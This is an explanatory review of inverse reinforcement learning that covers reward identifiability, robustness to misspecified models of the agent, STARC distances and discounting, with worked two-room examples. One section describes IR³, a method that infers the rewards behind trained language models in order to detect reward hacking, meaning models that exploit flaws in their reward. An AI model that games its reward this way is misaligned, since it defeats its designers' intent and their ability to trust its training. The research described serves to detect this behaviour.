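Sometimes the observer has plenty of data on how the new environment works but few demonstrations from the old one. For this case, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and solve the planning problem together, rather than estimating the reward first and then treating it as known when planning.

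Their method uses one Bellman equation for the old environment and one for the new. It solves a minimax problem to find a pair of value functions that satisfies both equations, with test functions chosen to expose where the equations fail. In the two-step approach, any error in solving the first equation carries over into the reward used in the second. Solving the equations jointly cancels the leading effect of this error, but errors in the estimated transitions remain.

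Hao and colleagues tested the method in a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. They had 25,000 episodes from the new environment and varied the number of demonstrations from the old one. With 2,500 demonstrations and a low temperature, the mean squared error in the new value function was 83.4 with the two-step approach and 6.7 with the joint one. The loss of the resulting policies was nearly the same, at 0.171 and 0.168, so a much better estimate of how well patients will do may change few treatment decisions.

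The method doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because Hao and colleagues first fix a normalisation, here with "no treatment" as the anchor action, and their guarantees concern the reward selected by that choice. In the two-room example, an observer would predict that the agent remains in B 2 per cent of the time after the swap if the anchor is "stay", and 37 per cent if it is "move". Joint estimation would bring the observer closer to whichever prediction the anchor implies.

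### Choosing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli object that the tolerance test can be hard to carry out for complicated data or uses, and that it gives only a yes or no answer. If two consistent rewards lead to slightly different results, the test fails just as it would if the results were completely different.

One proposal is for the observer to define, for each use, a loss L(r, x), which is how bad decision x would be if r were the true reward. The decision could be a policy, a prediction or a reward. The observer then picks the x with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards consistent with the data. If even this loss is too large, the data are not informative enough for the use, and the observer needs more.

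Suppose the observer has narrowed the set to the button and mixed rewards and wants to predict how often the agent will remain in B after the swap. The predictions are 20 and 63 per cent. The robust answer is halfway between them, 41.5 per cent, which can be wrong by at most 21.5 points. Picking one of the two rewards arbitrarily risks an error of 43 points. If the observer instead keeps every reward consistent with the data, the robust answer is 50 per cent and can be wrong by almost 50 points, so the data are useless for this prediction.

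Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that the data allow and returns the midpoint. In their example, Alice drives past balls, squares and triangles, which are worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The true difference in value to her between always steering right and always steering left is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons, left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, half the worst-case error of an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence. But the range includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show which policy Alice prefers.

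The algorithm's guarantees require that some reward strictly satisfy every constraint. No reward can do this if the observer assumes that a demonstrator is exactly optimal, because no policy can be better than optimal. The observer therefore has to allow that each demonstrator may fall somewhat short of optimal.

Planning for the worst case can also be too cautious, since one far-fetched reward may determine the decision. The centroid that Lazzati and Metelli propose elsewhere avoids this by averaging over the candidates. It depends only on the agent's policy and the states the agent visits, which makes it easy to compute but leaves out where the buttons lead. If two agents visit the same rooms and press the same buttons equally often, they get the same centroid even when their buildings are wired differently.

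### Measuring the distance between rewards

In a simulation, where the researcher knows the true reward, it is useful to have a single number for how far off a recovered reward is. Subtracting one table from the other doesn't work, because shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. *STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances that solve this problem. The version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) takes three steps:

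1. Replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide each result by its length, which removes differences in scale.
3. Take half the distance between the two.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. The paper gives a distance of about 0.5 for perpendicular rewards, but using ordinary Euclidean distance gives 0.71.

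*STARC* proves upper and lower bounds on regret. Suppose someone uses the recovered reward to choose between two policies. Their loss under the true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the two rewards. There is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times that distance. Both constants depend on the environment. Any other measure with both guarantees agrees with the STARC distance up to constant factors.

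The distance depends on the transitions, so the researcher has to compute it for the environment where the reward will be used. In the original two rooms, the button, mixed and room rewards are all at distance 0 from each other. After the swap in B, the button reward is 0.55 from the mixed reward and 0.71 from the room reward, to which it is exactly perpendicular.

A large distance doesn't always mean that a reward is unfit for its purpose. In the original building, the true reward of 0 in A and 1 in B is at a distance of 0.45 from the same reward with a fine of 3 for leaving B, although both have the same optimal policy. The STARC distance counts mistakes in comparing any two policies, including bad ones that a competent planner would never consider. *STARC* acknowledges that its definition of regret is strong and suggests that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures.

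### Rewards inferred from language models

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models trained with human feedback, aiming to work out from the finished model what the training rewarded. *IR³* (2026) does this to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing what its designers wanted.

The method compares the trained model with a baseline model. It assumes that training multiplied the baseline's probability of each response by the exponential of the reward, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. If training made one response three times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by ln 6, or 1.79. Calculating such ratios directly isn't practical, so the researchers mix one response from the trained model with several from the baseline and train a separate reward network to pick out the trained model's response. The baseline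 probabilities and the rescaling factor cancel in this task.

*IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same model. In its setup, each prompt is like a state in which the model makes a single choice, the whole response, and nothing follows. Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the reward has one free number per prompt.

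By the tolerance test, this is harmless when comparing responses to the same prompt or training another baseline model on the same prompts. But it matters when comparing rewards across prompts, for example to check whether training rewarded politeness in medical answers more than correctness in mathematical ones. If one treats each word as a separate action, shaping becomes possible again, and the observer can't tell how much of a response's reward belongs to each word.

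*Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the set of possible rewards. It argues that earlier work on language models inherits the ambiguity of ordinary IRL because that work gives every pair of preferred and rejected responses equal weight. Its method concentrates on failures, the pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and uses them to constrain the reward. The paper proves that this removes some of the wrong rewards. Such constraints can correct the order of responses and the gaps between their scores. If both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, however, the constraints can't fix the arbitrary number that can be added to all scores for that prompt, because adding it to both responses never changes which one scores higher.

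## What happens when the assumed model of the agent is wrong

The observer who found a reward difference of 2.77 between the two rooms assumed that the agent follows a softmax policy with a temperature of 1, has a discount factor of 0.5, and knows what the buttons do. All the earlier results depend on assumptions like these. A different assumption about how the agent chooses leads the observer to infer a different reward, and some wrong assumptions fit the behaviour perfectly.

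### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn about a person whose rationality is unknown. They use "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward into a policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the whole policy, which is deterministic, and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

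Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward at all. For the agent that goes to B and stays there, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted sum of rewards | 0 in A, 1 in B |
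| Minimises the discounted sum of rewards | 0 in A, −1 in B |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for "move" in A and "stay" in B, otherwise 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for "move" in A and "stay" in B, otherwise 0 |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere, or anything else |

Observing the agent in more environments can't show whether it likes B or dislikes B and always does the worst thing for itself. The two agents would behave identically in every building, because minimising the negative of a reward is the same as maximising the reward. If an assistant wrongly inferred the second, it would try to keep the agent out of B. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to an assistant that knows nothing about the reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss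 possible for any policy under any reward.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its description length, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

The simplest pair that fits produces the policy when its planner is applied to its reward, so describing the policy takes only a few more instructions than describing that pair. (The policy for a grid of 256 cells may be long when written out cell by cell, but if a short program can compute it by planning a route to a goal, only the length of that program counts.) A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table, so the descriptions of those pairs are at most a small constant c longer than the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward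 also takes only a few instructions, so the description lengths of a sensible pair and its opposite differ by at most c.

This depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character code and every other pair has an extremely long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the conversions just described never lengthen a description by more than c. That requirement seems fair for ordinary languages, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

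The constant can still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit. A difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. The prior might therefore happen to favour the right pair in a particular language, but it's hard to see why it would do so reliably, since a search for a minimum takes as many instructions as a search for a maximum.

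Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to model many such effects as mistakes rather than preferences. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, and their answers may change with the order of the questions. These judgements are information that the policy doesn't contain. Their argument for the conjecture is plausible, but the problem of the opposite reward doesn't depend on it.

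Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one could still divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

### Assumptions that could select it

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs.

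One weak assumption, that money adds to the agent's reward, can be enough to distinguish an agent that likes B and maximises its reward from one that dislikes B and minimises its reward. Suppose an observer offers the exactly optimal agent 1.5 for each step in A. If it is a maximiser that likes B by 1, it will go to A. If it is a minimiser that dislikes B, it will go to B, partly to avoid the money. But if the agent might find money unpleasant, both explanations fit its choice equally well.

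Another approach is to restrict the planner to a class that covers known human errors, such as impatience or aversion to risk, and to estimate how strong each error is. This works only if the class contains something close to the person's real planner. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with many models from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank as the models improved. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead learnt the planner from data, in a separate step from the reward, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

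Evidence from inside the agent may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob is unlikely to have them given the cards, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging by his confidence. The two rewards are opposite, but calling is rational in both cases. If Alice were a program, one could check its code to see whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. One would still have to know that a variable named after the cards represents the cards, and this kind of link is much harder to establish for a human brain.

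### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Most IRL methods assume one of three standard models of the agent: exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far the agent's behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward is wrong.

Let f be the model that the observer assumes and g the one that the agent really follows. If the true reward is R₂, the observer finds a reward R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂). The assumed model is robust to this error if

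f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent,

for all rewards R₁ and R₂. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in the environment, or more strictly if they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate also require that f gives an equivalent reward when it is correct, that f can produce every policy g can, and that f and g differ.

Their main tool is Lemma 2.2. If the assumed model f gives an equivalent reward when it is correct, then f is robust to the true model g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. Suppose first that g has this form and the observer finds f(R₁) = g(R₂). Then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so R₁ is equivalent to t(R₂), which is equivalent to R₂. For the other direction, suppose f is robust to g. Then f produces the policy g(R) from some reward t(R), and robustness makes t(R)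 equivalent to R. An error in the model is therefore harmless exactly when the agent still behaves like a correctly modelled agent with an equivalent reward.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality, taking every optimal action | None | The ranking isn't identifiable even without errors |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any rule that takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | A wrong temperature |
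| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | A wrong temperature |

The lemma explains why a model that assumes exact optimality isn't robust to any misspecification. A policy that takes every optimal action depends only on which actions are optimal. Replacing the reward with one that has the same optimal policies therefore doesn't change the policy, so g would have to equal f.

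Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality does much less harm if the observer only wants an optimal policy. Suppose an agent in the two rooms presses the better button 80 per cent of the time, however much better it is. Its true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, with a penalty of 3 for leaving B. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the buttons differ in value by 1.39 in both rooms, although the true differences are 0.5 in A and 3.5 in B. The observer still gets the correct optimal policy, but the inferred reward omits the penalty, so it wrongly ranks going back and forth above staying in A forever.

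The tolerance doesn't extend to maximum-causal-entropy agents, which may choose a suboptimal action most often because it gives them more options later. This caused the mistake in the earlier example, where B had a second "stay" button.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Under all three models, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong reward, although the error is sometimes mild. For the agent that chooses B 80 per cent of the time, if the reward depends only on the room, the inferred difference R(B) − R(A) is (ln 4)/γ. If the true discount factor is 0.5, the difference is 2.77, but an observer who assumes 0.9 infers 1.54. The observer still correctly infers that B is the better room, as they would with any positive discount factor.

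The size of the difference can still matter. If someone offers the agent 2 for each step in A, the observer will calculate that the remaining difference is −0.46 and predict that the agent will choose B 40 per cent of the time. The remaining difference is actually 0.77, and the agent chooses B 60 per cent of the time.

In other environments, a wrong discount factor also reverses the direction of the inferred preference. Suppose the agent chooses once between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 two steps later. Its discount factor is 0.5, so the later reward is worth 0.75 to it now, and it takes the immediate reward 56 per cent of the time. An observer who knows that the immediate reward is 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will calculate that the later reward is 0.93, mistaking the agent's impatience for a slight preference for the smaller reward.

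In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a reward with similar optimal policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that there is no such guarantee. It requires the inferred reward to be within a STARC distance of ε from the true reward, rather than equivalent to it. A distance of 1 means that the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. By Theorem 4, if potential shaping doesn't affect a model's policies, the model can't guarantee any ε below 0.5 when the discount factor is wrong, however small the error, in any environment where actions make a difference.

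The proof relies on shaping that fits the wrong discount factor. Let γ be the true factor and γ̂ the assumed one. An observer who assumes γ̂ can add γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward without changing the predicted policy. This equals

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless shaping for the real agent. The remainder is an actual reward for reaching certain states, and it outweighs everything else if Φ is large enough. Reversing the sign of Φ gives a reward that fits equally well but ranks policies in nearly the opposite way. The distance between these two rewards is almost 1, so at least one of them must be about 0.5 or more from the true reward.

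In the two rooms, suppose γ is 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.49. With Φ(A) = −1,000 and Φ(B) = 0, shaping the log of the policy gives this reward:

| Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 508.39 | 999.78 | −0.22 | −491.61 |

With a discount factor of 0.49, the reward function fits the 80 per cent policy exactly. With the true factor of 0.5, it is equivalent to the log of the policy plus 10 for every arrival in A, so the best plan is to go to A and stay there, the opposite of what the agent usually does. Starting from B, that plan is worth about 17, while staying in B is worth −0.45.

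This result requires extreme rewards. If the observer knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, the remainder could add at most 0.2 for arriving in A instead of B, which isn't enough to change the optimal policy here. The theorem rules out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, but it doesn't show that errors are typically large. Restricting the rewards may remove the problem if the true reward satisfies the restriction. In Skalse and Abate's simplest case, only one transition has a non-zero reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

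Theorem 5 gives the same limit of 0.5 for any error in the transition probabilities, however small. Its proof uses S′-redistribution instead of shaping. The earlier pair of rewards, −549 for arriving in B and 551 for failing, shows how much an error of one percentage point can matter. S′-redistribution isn't possible when rewards can't depend on the next state, but an error in the transitions still distorts the shaping term by the discount factor times the error in the expected next value.

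A small error in the observed policy can be just as harmful by this measure. The same paper proves that no continuous behavioural model guarantees any ε below 1 when the observed policy may be slightly wrong. A softmax agent that prefers B to A by 0.01 goes to B 50.1 per cent of the time, and one that prefers A by 0.01 goes to B 49.9 per cent of the time. Their policies are almost identical, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. Mistaking one for the other is less serious than it sounds because both agents are nearly indifferent. The STARC distance ignores scale, so it counts a reversed preference of 0.01 as a complete failure.

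### Agents that don't discount exponentially

A single discount factor may be the wrong model. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives an example with k = 1. A person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). They can go home at any point, which gives 0 and ends the episode.

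Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The person's preference reverses although nothing about the gym has changed. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

What the person does depends on how they deal with the reversal:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
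- A naïve agent plans as if its preferences won't change, so it buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it goes home without buying.

An observer who assumes that the agent is exactly optimal and discounts exponentially would misread the naïve agent. The agent buys a membership and goes straight home, which is optimal only if buying is at least as good as doing nothing. The observer would therefore conclude that the purchase, which costs the agent 1, is harmless or even pleasant.

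Knowing the right kind of agent doesn't remove the ambiguity. For softmax versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, Theorems 6 and 7 show that the policy determines the reward up to a generalised form of potential shaping. This includes every change that shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, where the Q-values are those of that type of agent. Unlike ordinary shaping, it has no simple formula, so one has to calculate the new reward backwards from the end of the episode. (The results assume that every episode ends, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity.)

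The remaining ambiguity matters if someone uses the reward with a different discount function. Theorem 9 applies to nearly every environment with a bounded length when the agent's weight on the next step, relative to the current one, isn't γ. It shows that for every true reward, some other reward explains the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. An assistant meant to plan for the gym member without reproducing the reversals therefore couldn't rely on the recovered reward. It would also have to decide whether to serve the member's preference from before or after the purchase.

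### Preferences and beliefs

Economists treat the agent's beliefs as part of the same problem. The two rooms then have nine unknown numbers: four rewards, the discount factor, and, for each button in each room, the probability with which the agent believes it leads to B. A softmax policy gives only two numbers. Rawat and Rust describe the usual solution, rational expectations, which assumes that the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, which the observer can estimate from data.

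Rational expectations is a strong assumption, and it can reverse the inferred preference when the agent is wrong about what its actions do. Suppose someone swaps the buttons in both rooms, and the agent that likes B doesn't notice. It still presses "move" in A and "stay" in B 80 per cent of the time, but both buttons now lead to A. An observer who assumes rational expectations will conclude that A's reward is 2.77 higher than B's, and this reward fits the behaviour exactly.

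One way to learn about beliefs is to study a task where the reward is known, as in the tennis study mentioned earlier. Rawat and Rust note that that study also required restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs.

Identifying the discount factor also requires outside information, and many studies just assume a value. Rawat and Rust credit Abbring and Daljord (2020) with showing that choices identify it under rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards. The earlier example with two halls, where the reward for choosing red comes at an exit one or two steps away, shows how such a restriction can work. The log odds of choosing red are 0.5 in the first hall and 0.25 in the second. If the observer knows that the exit reward is the same for both halls and that nothing else distinguishes the colours, the extra step must account for the whole difference, so the discount factor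 is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5.

### Checking the model of the agent

The simplest check is whether any reward of the assumed form fits the policy. This check is useless if the reward can depend on the action, because a reward equal to the log of the policy always fits under a softmax model. If the reward depends only on the state, the check can fail. On the grid of 256 cells with five actions, a softmax policy gives 1,024 equations, but the reward has only 255 unknown differences. A state-only reward therefore fits only if the policy satisfies at least 769 further conditions.

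In the two rooms, the only such condition is that the agent must choose B equally often from both. In the earlier case, the agent chooses B 80 per cent of the time from A and 95 per cent of the time from B, so the log odds differ by 1.56. With 100 recorded visits to A and 400 to B, the standard error of that difference is about 0.34, so the observer can reject the model. But the observer can't tell from this whether the reward depends on the action or the agent misunderstands a button.

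The check also misses some serious errors. If someone has swapped the buttons in both rooms without the agent noticing, the model passes, although it fails if only the buttons in room A are swapped, because the agent's choices in A then suggest that A is better and its choices in B suggest the opposite. A model with the wrong discount factor always passes in this building, because the error rescales the inferred difference equally in both rooms.

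Varying the delay can test the form of discounting. Suppose an agent in the two halls discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Its log odds of choosing red are 1/2 and 1/3, which an exponential model fits with a discount factor of 0.67. In a third hall, three steps from the exit, the exponential model predicts log odds of 0.22, while the agent's are 0.25. This difference is so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 20,000 choices in the third hall.

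Good predictions on fresh data from the same environment don't prove that the recovered reward reflects the agent's preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a flexible reward can fit recording errors and unavailable options as if they were preferences. A driver who never takes a certain road may dislike it or be unable to use it. The review recommends testing whether a method recovers preferences by using real interventions, or data whose true parameters the researcher knows.

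One such intervention is to offer the agent a known reward. If the agent received 2 for each step in A, a discount factor of 0.5 would predict that it chooses B 60 per cent of the time, and a discount factor of 0.9 would predict 40 per cent. If no experiment is possible, the observer can at least repeat the inference under a range of assumptions. As the assumed discount factor rises from 0.3 to 0.95, the inferred difference between the two rooms falls from 4.62 to 1.46. B remains the better room throughout, but the data don't determine how much better it is.
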